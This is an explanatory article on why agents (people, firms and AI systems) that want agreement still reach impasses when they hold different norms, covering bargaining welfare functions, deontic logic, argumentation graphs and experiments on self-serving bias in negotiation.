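# Reaching agreement among agents that share goals but hold different norms

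## What does it mean to share a goal but hold different norms?

Agents (people, firms, states or computer programs) that want the same result can still fail to agree on how to get it, often because they hold different norms. A norm is a standard for what agents ought to do or which outcome they ought to choose. The main work on such failures comes from bargaining theory, research on multi-agent systems (several autonomous programs acting in one environment) and formal studies of argument.

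Suppose two rescue robots reach a flooding building with one hour left. A man with a crushed chest is trapped at the north end, and freeing him would take the whole hour. Three people with lighter injuries are trapped at the south end, and freeing all three would also take the hour. Shifting the rubble at either end takes both robots. The hospital's robot must treat the sickest first, while the fire service's robot must save the greatest number. Neither robot is wrong about the facts, and by either standard any rescue is better than none. But if each drives to its own end of the building, all four people drown. This is an impasse, in which the parties fail to agree although some available agreement would leave them all better off.

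### What the agents share

People use "the same goal" loosely, and it helps to separate three situations that go by that name.

In the strictest sense, agents share a goal when they have identical payoffs, so that every outcome is equally good for each of them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish identical goals from symmetric ones, such as those of two athletes who both want a medal that only one can win. Teammates who win or lose together come closer to having identical goals, but even they usually care who scores the winning point, so identical goals are rare among people. They are easier to arrange among AI systems, because a designer can give several systems the same objective. The rescue robots do not share a goal in this strict sense, because they rank the two rescues differently even though both are meant to save people.

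Identical payoffs do not guarantee success either. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned the US practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Both were meant to clear the road, and each was competent by its own convention, but together they failed to clear it in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%). Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The experimenters created the clash deliberately, in models that are now several generations old, so the 77.5% does not estimate how often such clashes happen in practice.

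Talking usually solves this kind of problem. When agents have identical preferences, one can announce what it will do and the other can go along with it, because the speaker gains nothing by lying, nor the listener by deviating.

Agents share a goal in a weaker sense when they all want to reach some agreement but differ about which one. The rescue robots are in this position, which a table of payoffs describes exactly. Each cell gives the hospital robot's score, then the fire robot's. The numbers come from a version of the standard game Bach or Stravinsky in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

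| | Fire robot goes north | Fire robot goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot goes north | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Hospital robot goes south | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither party can do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed. Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be what the two parties get from the pair π = (π₁, π₂). Then π is an equilibrium if no alternative π₁′ makes V₁(π₁′, π₂) larger than V₁(π), and likewise for party 2. Both robots going north is an equilibrium because, although the fire robot would prefer the south, going there alone would lower its score from 2 to 0. Both going south is an equilibrium for the same reason. Splitting up is not, since either robot would gain by joining the other.

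An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change makes one party better off without making another worse off. Both joint rescues are Pareto-optimal. Moving from north to south raises the fire robot's score and lowers the hospital robot's.

A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal, and the same table shows it. Suppose the hospital robot goes north with probability 3/5 and the fire robot with probability 2/5. Neither can improve on this by itself, so it is also a Nash equilibrium. But the robots end up at different ends 52% of the time, and each scores 1.2 on average, which is worse for both than either joint rescue. An equilibrium can therefore be a trap that both parties would happily leave together. (A coin toss that both can see, with a promise to follow it, would give each robot 2.5 on average. That works neatly because the table is symmetric, and many real cases are not.)

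A bargaining problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the parties all want to reach one of them but have conflicting preferences about which. Talking helps less here than in the driving case. If each robot announces "I am going to my end" and means it, they are no closer to agreeing.

Agents can also share a job while following different rules. Say both robots now agree to free the man first. The hospital forbids moving a patient with a chest injury until a doctor approves, and the fire service requires its crews to clear the building at once. Even with identical payoffs, the robots could be unable to agree, because their rules conflict over what each may do. Discussion won't resolve the conflict if neither has the authority to drop its employer's rule. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) gives a computing example, an online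 community in which every resource provider has its own normative system, or set of norms. This raises the questions of how one provider's system can authorise access in another's and how a global policy can regulate the local ones.

### Three things called a norm

In much of computer science and law, a norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something. Deontic logic, the logic of such rules, has three operators. O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that p is permitted, and F(p) that p is forbidden. For the hospital's robot, O(treat the sickest first), P(use the crane) and F(move a patient without approval) might all hold. In the standard system, O is enough to define the other two, since F(p) means O(not p), and P(p) means that O(not p) does not hold. Anything obligatory in this system is also permitted.

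In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues found no consensus on the parts of a norm, but every scheme they surveyed includes an operator, a behaviour and an addressee (an agent, a role or an organisation). Many also include a context, sanctions, and conditions that switch the norm on and off. One of their examples obliges the intermediary in a stock exchange share sale to agree to the contract's terms, anywhere in the USA, between noon and midnight on a single day. These details matter because two norms that look contradictory may never apply at the same time.

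*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the common distinction between regulative norms, which direct action and take the three operators, and constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, "A patient with no pulse at the wrist counts as critical" is a constitutive norm. It doesn't oblige anyone to do anything unless another norm refers to critical patients.

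Game theorists often use "norm" differently, to mean a principle for choosing among outcomes. Complicated games have many equilibria, and the players need some way to select one. Stastny and colleagues express such principles as welfare functions, formulas that score an outcome for the group as a whole. One party may favour the largest total payoff and another the largest payoff for whoever gets least. Here the payoffs record what each party gets, and the norm is a separate standard for judging them. The robots' table is cruder because it includes each robot's norm in that robot's score. That is good enough for finding equilibria, but it doesn't show whether a robot's preference comes from a principle or from self-interest.

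A norm may also be a ranking of values. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of the debate over taxes. Some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides agree on what effects the policies would have, and both regard equality and enterprise as good, but they disagree about which matters more.

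Which methods can resolve a clash depends on which of these kinds of norm is involved. Curtailment narrows one norm so that it no longer covers the troublesome cases, which requires a rule with a defined scope. Priority rules, which say which norm gives way, also work on explicit rules. Norm-adaptive policies can follow different norms depending on what the other agent does, and so far they have mainly been used with principles for choosing among outcomes. Value-based argumentation works on rankings of values. Aggregation, which merges several parties' norms into one collective decision, is less tied to a single kind of norm, though its procedure changes with what the parties submit.

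### How agents come to hold different norms

When two agents disagree, often neither has made a mistake. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines a social norm by behaviour, as a regularity in a community that members maintain by how they react to those who conform and those who don't. Similar communities must also be able to settle on different regularities, and this condition explains much normative disagreement.

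In sharecropping, for example, a labourer pays the landowner with part of the harvest. Sharing the crop spreads the risk of a bad year, which helps explain why such contracts are common, but soil and weather don't determine the shares. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil, rainfall and size of holdings. A landowner from one village and a labourer from another could both want a contract but propose different splits, each thinking their own was normal.

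Artificial agents come to hold different norms in the same way. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the final prices varied with the history of each group's interactions. If identical algorithms in identical markets develop different norms, there is little reason to expect agents from different companies, trained on different data, to start with the same ones.

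### Normative disagreement and its neighbours

Normative disagreement means that agents hold different principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit all of them. Several other problems look much like it to an outside observer, but each needs a different solution.

A factual disagreement is about what is true or what will happen. If the fire robot believed that the man was already dead, better evidence could end the dispute. Better evidence would not settle the tax debate, because the parties already accept the same forecasts. The distinction is less clear for constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. Two robots might both accept "critical patients first" but differ over who counts as critical, which sounds like a medical question but may be a difference of definition. Boella and colleagues describe work on this problem, in which institutions implement the same set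 of norms differently because they understand its terms differently.

In a plain conflict of interest, each party wants more for itself. Two aid agencies sharing one truck might both say "the truck should go where it is needed most", each meaning its own camp. One way to tell interest from principle is to swap the roles. An agency is applying a norm if it favours allocation by need even when the other camp is needier, but not if it then switches to "whoever paid for the fuel". Stastny and colleagues build a version of this test into their formalism by requiring welfare functions to be impartial, so that an outcome's score stays the same when the players trade places. The swap is hard to carry out on people but often easy with software, since an experimenter can run the same agent in the other role. However, a principled party may have chosen its principle because it benefits from it, and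 many real disputes involve both interest and principle.

Miscommunication is easier to resolve than a normative disagreement. If the robots arrive from opposite sides, they may agree to start at "the near end" but mean different ends. A clearer message fixes that, but a normative disagreement remains even when communication is perfect, and clear messages may only make it more obvious.

The most troublesome distinction in this literature is between normative disagreement and normative conflict. Santos and colleagues define a normative conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. This requires two norms that apply at once, but not two parties. A single robot under O(enter the building) and F(enter the building) has a normative conflict without any disagreement. Two robots that both accept both rules agree about their norms but face the same conflict. Disagreement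 can also exist without conflict, since each rescue robot can obey its own single norm without contradiction. Their disagreement becomes a normative conflict only when someone puts both norms in force over the pair, for example by placing the robots under a joint command that adopts the rules of both services.

Two norms conflict most clearly when one obliges an agent to do something and the other prohibits it, because whatever the agent does breaks one of them. The conflict is weaker when one norm permits what the other prohibits. For example, an agent that may enter a building under one norm but must not under another can stay outside and violate neither. Some of the researchers Santos and colleagues survey therefore call the second case an inconsistency and reserve "conflict" for the first.

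Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" on its own in yet another sense, for cases where agents with different goals end up with an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. They use "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Normative disagreement can lead to either. The driving models had one goal but incompatible conventions, so their failure was miscoordination. Two trading agents that both want a deal but have different ideas of a fair one would be in conflict. Both failures arise in much the same way, because there are several acceptable ways to cooperate and each agent follows its own.

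### Disagreement as a graph of arguments

Agents that disagree can give reasons, and several approaches to norms use a formal method for weighing reasons against each other. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to study how people argue and how to implement it on computers. His argumentation framework is a graph in which the nodes are arguments and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. The framework ignores everything else about the arguments, including their content.

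Take three arguments about the north end of the building:

- A: Engineers propped up the north stair this morning.
- B: The north stair is about to fall, so nobody should use it.
- C: The robots should use the north stair, because it is the quickest way to the man.

In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin use a simple example graph in which argument A attacks argument B, and B attacks argument C. An extension is a set of arguments that a reasonable agent can accept together, and the tests for acceptance differ between kinds of extension.

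A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. Here {A, C} is conflict-free, and so are the empty set and each argument alone, while {A, B} and {B, C} are not. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {B} and {C} are not admissible, because {B} does not attack A and {C} does not attack B. The admissible sets are the empty set, {A} and {A, C}.

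A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The only one here is {A, C}. The grounded extension is the most cautious position that still accepts whatever is beyond challenge. For a finite graph, we build it by accepting every unattacked argument, deleting the arguments those attack, and repeating until no more can be accepted. Here, A is accepted and B is deleted, which leaves C unattacked, so C is accepted too. The result is again {A, C}, so the robots should take the stair.

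The two kinds of extension differ when arguments attack each other. Let D be "free the man, because he is the sickest" and E be "free the three, because that saves more lives". D and E attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, {D} and {E}, and the grounded extension is empty. Someone who accepts any argument that appears in at least one preferred extension can defend either rescue, but if they accept only arguments that appear in all of them, they can defend neither.

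Bench-Capon calls a dispute resoluble when it has exactly one preferred extension. He proves that a finite graph in which no argument attacks itself can have two or more preferred extensions only if it contains a cycle of even length, such as the one between D and E. A graph with no cycles always has exactly one, and a program can find it in time proportional to the number of attacks. Normative disagreements tend to produce even cycles, which can leave a dispute with more than one preferred extension.

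A cycle can also come from a disagreement about facts rather than norms. "The man is alive" and "the man is dead" attack each other, and the right response is to check which is true. Dung's graph represents both kinds of conflict the same way because it leaves out what the arguments are about. Bench-Capon therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes and lets an attack fail when the audience ranks the target's value higher than the attacker's.

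### Two research traditions

The study of norms as rules grew out of deontic logic, whose modern form dates from a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Computer scientists took it up because software specifications usually ruled out illegal behaviour altogether, which left designers no way to say what should happen when it occurred anyway. Deontic logic lets a designer describe an act as forbidden but still possible. Norms then work as soft constraints that agents can break, so the system needs some way to notice violations and respond to them.

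Researchers combined this work with research on agents to develop the normative multi-agent system. Boella and colleagues defined it in 2006 as a multi-agent system combined with normative systems, in which agents can decide whether to follow explicit norms and the normative systems determine how far agents may change them. Participants in a 2007 workshop agreed on a broader definition, which Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) reported in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*. It requires mechanisms with which agents can set down, pass on, revise, enforce and reason about norms, and detect when someone has kept or broken one. The change reflected a shift from a legalistic view of norms towards an interactionist one. In the legalistic view, norms come from above and agents comply mostly for fear of sanctions. In the interactionist view, norms can emerge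 among the agents, and blame or exclusion is often enough to sustain them.

Most of the tools in this tradition assume that somebody has written the norms down, which is a less safe assumption for agents built on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit, logical rules of older multi-agent systems with norms that are now found in natural-language prompts and in what a model absorbed during training. A program can compare O(p) with F(p) only after someone has established that an agent follows O(p). Anagnou and Salge add that the field's usual account of how norms emerge assumes a mechanism that the experimenter designed, and with a language model the researcher may not know the mechanism. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), a chapter they later updated to cover language-model agents, Boer and Sileno find surprisingly little of the older work in current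 agentic systems.

Bargaining theory started from payoffs instead of rules. In 1950 John Nash proposed conditions that a reasonable settlement between two parties should meet and derived a solution from them. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution in 1975. In the 1950s Thomas Schelling asked how parties who would all gain from a deal settle on one of the many available, and pointed to focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. Much of the later work compares principles to determine which one a group should adopt. Stastny and colleagues observe that researchers have paid far less attention to what happens when the parties have already adopted different principles.

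## Why do parties who all want an agreement fail to reach one?

How hard it is to agree depends partly on the payoffs. Some payoffs make one agreement obvious, while others leave several that a reasonable party could defend. Stastny and colleagues sort games on this basis, and the table gives an example of each type. Both players choose B or S, and each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

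| Type of game | Both play B | Both play S | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In pure coordination, the players don't care which good outcome they reach, as when drivers must all pull over to the same side.

The rescue robots face the symmetric bargaining problem. A two-player game is symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is attainable too. The robots favour different rescues, but each can make the same arguments for its favourite as the other can. The shared coin toss treats them alike, giving each an average payoff of 2.5.

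Under the more familiar principles of fairness, no option beats a fair coin in a symmetric game, but Stastny and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that every impartial welfare function recommends it. The sum of the payoffs is 5 whichever rescue the robots choose, so it gives no reason to prefer a fair coin to a loaded one. The sum of the squared payoffs is also impartial, and it is 13 for either rescue but only 12.5 for the expected payoffs of a fair coin toss, though a formula that rewards inequality is an odd measure of fairness.

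Without the coin, symmetry is not enough to ensure that the robots coordinate. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, but in the robots' game this is the poor equilibrium, in which they often go to different ends.

In the asymmetric game, (4, 1) is attainable but (1, 4) is not. Suppose two towns, Ashby and Thorpe, can get a grant for a shared well only if both name the same site in their applications. A well at Brook would give Ashby 4 units of water a day and Thorpe 1. A well at Summit would give each town 2. Tossing a coin between the sites would give Ashby 3 units on average and Thorpe 1.5. Thorpe's council can object that Summit would divide the water equally, and Ashby's that Summit would yield less water in total. Neither objection was possible in the symmetric game.

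Principles of fairness can still rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player does slightly better under (1, 11), but no reasonable impartial standard supports it. Impartiality means that (1, 11) is as good as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better for both players than (11, 1), so a player who insists on (1, 11) is being selfish. This test doesn't help the towns, because none of (2, 2), (4, 1) and (1, 4) is better for both towns than either of the others.

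### Four ways to score an agreement

Let V₁ and V₂ be what the two parties get from an outcome, and d₁ and d₂ what they get if they fail to agree. Let M₁ and M₂ be the most each could get from any outcome. Four welfare functions dominate the literature:

- Utilitarian: V₁ + V₂. The best outcome has the largest total.
- Egalitarian: min{V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂}. The best outcome has the largest gain for whoever gains least.
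- Nash: (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂). The best outcome has the largest product of gains.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: |(V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) − (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂)|. Here the best Pareto-optimal outcome has the smallest score. The parties' gains should be in the same ratio as the most that each could have gained.

For the towns, d₁ and d₂ are both 0, M₁ is 4 and M₂ is 2.

| | Brook | Summit | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
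| Water for Ashby, Thorpe | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Total (largest is best) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Smallest gain (largest is best) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Product (largest is best) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (smallest is best) | 2 | 1 | **0** |

A fair coin maximizes the product of the two towns' expected payoffs. If the towns choose Brook with probability p, Ashby expects 2 + 2p and Thorpe expects 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = 1/2.

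The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules happen to give the same result here, but a small change makes all four rules differ. Suppose Ashby has an old well that will give it 1 unit if the grant falls through, so d₁ is 1. The utilitarian rule still selects Brook, where the total is largest, because its formula doesn't include what each town gets if talks fail. The Nash rule now requires choosing Brook 75% of the time, Kalai-Smorodinsky 57% and the egalitarian rule 33%. Under these three rules, Ashby gets more water than before because it has less to lose if talks fail. People also disagree about whether a town deserves more for that reason.

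### Which conditions should a fair rule meet?

Bargaining theorists compare these rules by the conditions, or axioms, that each satisfies. Stastny and colleagues list five axioms. All four rules satisfy Pareto-optimality and impartiality, but they differ on the other three.

| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to rescaling | no | no | yes | yes |
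| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Resource monotonicity | no | yes | no | in a weaker form |

*Invariance to rescaling* requires that the choice not depend on the units used for each party's payoff. If we count Thorpe's water in tenths of a unit, Brook becomes (4, 10) and Summit becomes (2, 20). The total is then larger at Summit (22 against 14) and the smallest gain is larger at Brook (4 against 2), so the utilitarian and egalitarian rules swap sites. The other two rules still lead to the fair coin. We can avoid the problem with water by measuring both towns' supplies in the same unit. But if the payoffs measure how much each town wants or needs the water, it is unclear what the same unit would be. The utilitarian rule requires such comparisons between parties, which people who insist on invariance usually think are impossible.

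*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the choice between two outcomes depend only on those two. Suppose surveyors find a third site, Cliff, that would give Ashby 6 units and Thorpe none. Under the Nash rule, the towns still toss a fair coin between Brook and Summit. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, they still don't choose Cliff, but they now choose Brook 80% of the time, which gives Ashby 3.6 units and Thorpe 1.2 on average. A supporter of this result could say that Ashby is now giving up more and deserves something for it, while a critic could say that a site nobody will use shouldn't affect the division.

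*Resource monotonicity* requires that an improvement in the options leave nobody worse off. Suppose a better pump raises Thorpe's supply from a well at Brook from 1 to 1.4. Under the Nash rule, the towns now always choose Brook, and Thorpe's supply falls from an average of 1.5 to 1.4. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives both towns more (3.25 and 1.625). But it guarantees that nobody loses only when each party's best possible payoff stays the same, and Thorpe lost 0.3 units when Cliff was discovered. The utilitarian rule does worse with Cliff, since the towns would have to build there and Thorpe would get nothing. Under the egalitarian rule, both towns already get 2 at Summit and would switch only to an option that gave each at least as much.

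No rule can satisfy all five conditions. Nash proved that, when the parties can randomise between outcomes, only his rule meets the two shared conditions as well as invariance and independence, but it fails monotonicity. Kalai and Smorodinsky derived their rule by replacing independence with the weaker form of monotonicity.

The game does not determine which condition to give up. Both councils can accept the figures for every site and the proofs of what each condition implies, and still disagree about whether an unused site should matter or whether Thorpe's need is comparable with Ashby's, because these are questions about what ought to count. Facts can narrow the choice, as when both payoffs are in litres, but someone still has to decide whether litres are the right thing to compare.

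One objection is that another branch of bargaining theory derives a single division from facts about the game. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) sets out the standard model, in which two parties take turns proposing how to split a gain, and each round of delay multiplies its value by δ, a number below 1. Reasoning backwards from later rounds shows that the first proposer should ask for 1/(1 + δ) of the gain and the other party should accept at once. If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. The result depends only on who proposes first and how much value each round of delay removes.

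But this model predicts what self-interested parties will do under a fixed procedure, so a council that thinks the division unfair has no reason to regard it as right and may reject it. The model also predicts that bargaining never breaks down. Autor contrasts this with strikes, which hurt both sides even though they could have agreed to the eventual terms at the start.

### Failure without selfishness

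Suppose each council files its application according to its own principle and doesn't adapt to the other. A council that follows the Nash rule obeys a public coin toss. The table shows the average amounts of water, with Ashby's first.

| | Thorpe: largest total | Thorpe: largest minimum | Thorpe: largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby: largest total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| Ashby: largest minimum | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
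| Ashby: largest product | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 3, 1.5 |

Whenever the principles differ, both towns do worse than if they had both followed the coin.

In the most familiar failure, Ashby wants the largest total and Thorpe wants the largest minimum. Each principle favours the town that holds it, so an observer might suspect both councils of presenting self-interest as principle. But the councils can also fail to agree when the principles are switched. Ashby, now wanting the largest minimum, applies for Summit, although it would get 4 units at Brook and only 2 at Summit. Thorpe, now wanting the largest total, applies for Brook, although it would get 2 units at Summit and only 1 at Brook. Neither town gets any water, even though each applied for the site that is better for the other, so an impasse does not require selfishness.

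Different principles are not quite enough to cause failure either. If Thorpe's council knew that Ashby had irrevocably applied for Brook, it could apply for Brook too and get 1 unit instead of none. The towns end up with nothing only if they learn of each other's choices too late or are unwilling to give way. Stastny and colleagues discuss the first possibility in the case of companies that train negotiating software separately and deploy it without consulting each other. Refusing to give way can also make sense, because a reputation for giving way may encourage others to hold out.

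The impasse also depends on what the towns can trade. If Ashby could pipe 1.5 units to Thorpe, a well at Brook would leave each with 2.5. This gives the largest possible total, minimum and product, so it satisfies three of the four rules. In a review of experiments on law and economics, McAdams (1998) describes a test by Harrison and McKee of how much such side payments matter. Pairs picked a number from a list, and each number paid the two people different amounts. When they couldn't share the money afterwards, none of 12 decisions produced the largest total. When they could, 15 of 17 pairs reached the largest total if one person controlled the choice, and 33 of 34 reached it if both had to agree.

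Side payments raise the question of how to divide the money, and people have norms about that as well. McAdams also reports experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer, who gave one member of each pair the power to choose the outcome. When the experimenters said nothing about whether this person deserved that power, 61% of pairs split the money almost equally. When the person had won a game and the experimenters said the win had earned the right to choose, only 32% did. More than 90% of choices still produced the largest total. The payoffs were the same throughout, so the splits changed because people saw the chooser's claim differently. Agreement stayed high, perhaps because both members of a pair had seen the same game and heard the same statement.

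### The accident lawsuit

Real disputants rarely start with such a simple shared history. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a more realistic case. According to Autor's account, pairs of students read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Everyone knew that both sides had the same file. A judge had also read it and set an award, but the students didn't know the amount.

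Before negotiating, each student wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The student playing the driver then received $10 to bargain with, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash. The pair had 30 minutes, divided into six periods. In each period, they submitted offers simultaneously and settled at the midpoint if the offers overlapped. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each side paid $25,000 in fees.

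If the case went to judgment, the motorcyclist would keep only $5,560 after fees, and the driver would pay $55,560 in all. Any immediate settlement between those figures would have left both better off.

Some students learned which side they were on before reading the file. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their estimates. McAdams reports that 28% of pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. The two sides' estimates differed only among students who had known their role while reading. The researchers attribute this to self-serving bias. People who know their side while reading give more weight to whatever helps it, which is easier than changing an unbiased estimate they have already made.

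The estimates mix disagreement about a fact, the judge's award, with disagreement about fairness, which is partly a question of norms. In a 1993 version of the experiment, which McAdams also describes, the motorcyclists' guesses at the award averaged $14,527 higher than the drivers', and the settlements they considered fair averaged $17,709 higher. The gap in fairness predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap in guesses. Raising the legal costs did not significantly change how often pairs settled, which is hard to explain if people care only about money. But the two gaps were close in size and had a common cause, so we can't tell from these results how many pairs would have failed to settle over fairness alone.

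The same team then tried to remove the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students and asked both people in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' guesses at the award was about $4,700 with the list and $21,800 without it. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had only told participants about the bias, which had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

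Across both conditions, the two sides' guesses in the pairs that failed to settle were $41,800 apart on average. Settling at once would have saved each pair at least $50,000 in combined fees, so both sides would typically have expected some early deal to leave them better off than the judgment. Fewer fees are left to save as the rounds pass, and eventually a gap of that size is enough to prevent a deal even between people who care only about money.

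These samples are small. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs competing hypotheses against the new data, shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference in settlement. Spamann (2024) also counts the result as replicated. That seems generous for the frequency of impasse. Knowing one's role early probably makes failure more likely, but the original difference of 22 percentage points is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

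### Entitlements and comparisons

Self-serving bias has more scope when people bring claims from the past, because they can then appeal to more principles of fair division. Suppose a failing firm has promised one creditor $80,000 and another $40,000, and has $90,000 left. Dividing the money in proportion to the claims gives them $60,000 and $30,000. Making each lose the same amount gives $65,000 and $25,000. Dividing it equally, with neither getting more than it was promised, gives $50,000 and $40,000. Each division follows a recognisable principle, and the creditors will tend to prefer different ones.

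Gächter and Riedl (2005) studied bargaining in the laboratory between people whose claims added up to more than there was to share. The claims, which they call moral property rights, had no legal force, but they affected people's opening offers, their concessions, how long they bargained and whether they agreed at all. If Gächter and Riedl are right, a negotiator who knows only the current payoffs and legal rights will misjudge which offers the other side will accept.

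People can also agree on a principle and apply it differently. Teachers' unions and school boards often argue about what comparable districts pay, and each side can choose which districts count as comparable. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of such negotiations in Pennsylvania, which found a self-serving bias in these comparisons and a link between the bias and impasse. The study involved professional negotiators and real salaries, but it is weaker evidence of cause. As Autor points out, the negotiators may have answered strategically, and some other feature of a district could produce both the biased lists and the strikes.

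Climate policy presents the same problem on a larger scale. Stastny and colleagues compare clashes between AI systems to it, citing Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal (2002) on fairness principles for sharing the burden. A country that industrialised early bears less of the burden if each state's share depends on its current emissions rather than all its past emissions.

### How self-serving are people's norms?

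People tend to prefer norms that favour them. In an experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff describe, participants imagined that one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours. The 10-hour worker would get $25 under equal total pay and $35.71 under equal hourly pay. On average, participants cast as the 10-hour worker thought they should get $35.24, close to equal hourly pay. Those cast as the 7-hour worker thought the other person should get $30.29, about halfway between the two amounts.

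Much of this bias seems to be sincere. In the lawsuit, the students recorded their estimates before negotiating and earned money for an accurate guess, but their guesses still favoured their own side. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a similar study by Simon and colleagues, in which people took a role in a case and then gave their own verdict on the evidence. Their verdicts tended to favour their assigned side, although they had no settlement to negotiate. Sincere bias is harder to deal with than bluffing, because a bluffer knows that a lower offer is acceptable.

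Training doesn't seem to remove this self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier studies found self-serving judgments of fairness among lawyers as well as law students. Lawyers' predictions in their own cases also lean towards their clients. But Spamann cautions that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so only random assignment can show that the role causes the bias.

There are limits on which norms people will adopt. Bicchieri and Mercier, in *Self-serving biases and public justifications in trust games*, consider a game in which one player sends money to another, who can send some back. Returning a favour can conflict with reducing inequality in this game, and Xiao and Bicchieri had earlier found that people reciprocate less when doing so would increase inequality. Bicchieri and Mercier asked outsiders to judge such choices, and the answers supported the idea that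 people pick the norm that serves them when others would accept it as reasonable. By that standard, the second player's earlier demand for (1, 11) would be unreasonable, but either town's demand would be acceptable.

Bias also matters more in some negotiations than in others. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that pairs with more biased views of fairness had longer simulated strikes, and that complicated information made the bias worse. Disclosing more may therefore not help parties agree, because it gives each side more facts to choose from. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports that overconfident people feel entitled to a larger share whatever the size of the gain, but that the size affects whether they reach agreement. When the gain was large, they started far apart but made concessions until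 they agreed. When it was small, their opening proposals were closer, but they were reluctant to concede and often failed to agree.

In all these studies, the norm that people defend is usually one that benefits them, so we can learn little from the studies about the case where each town holds the principle that favours the other. Such cases may be uncommon among people, because people's roles influence which principle they adopt. An artificial agent could easily end up in one if its designer chose a welfare function before knowing which side of a negotiation the agent would be on.

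Plenty of real bargaining does end in agreement, and shared norms may help. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field*, examined sequences of offers in seven settings, including used-car sales, rickshaw fares, injury claims and international tariffs. In all seven, people favoured offers halfway between the previous two. They also show that self-interested bargainers with private information could produce this pattern, so it needn't come from a sense of fairness. Splitting the difference lets the parties settle without agreeing on what either of them deserves. But it rewards extreme opening offers, and people who feel entitled to more will tend to start further apart.

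## What happens when learning agents are trained on different ideas of fairness?

The two councils end up without a well because each applies its own principle and neither adapts. Stastny and colleagues tested whether agents trained by reinforcement learning also fail this way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, which gives the agent's next action (or the probability of each action) for every history it might have observed.

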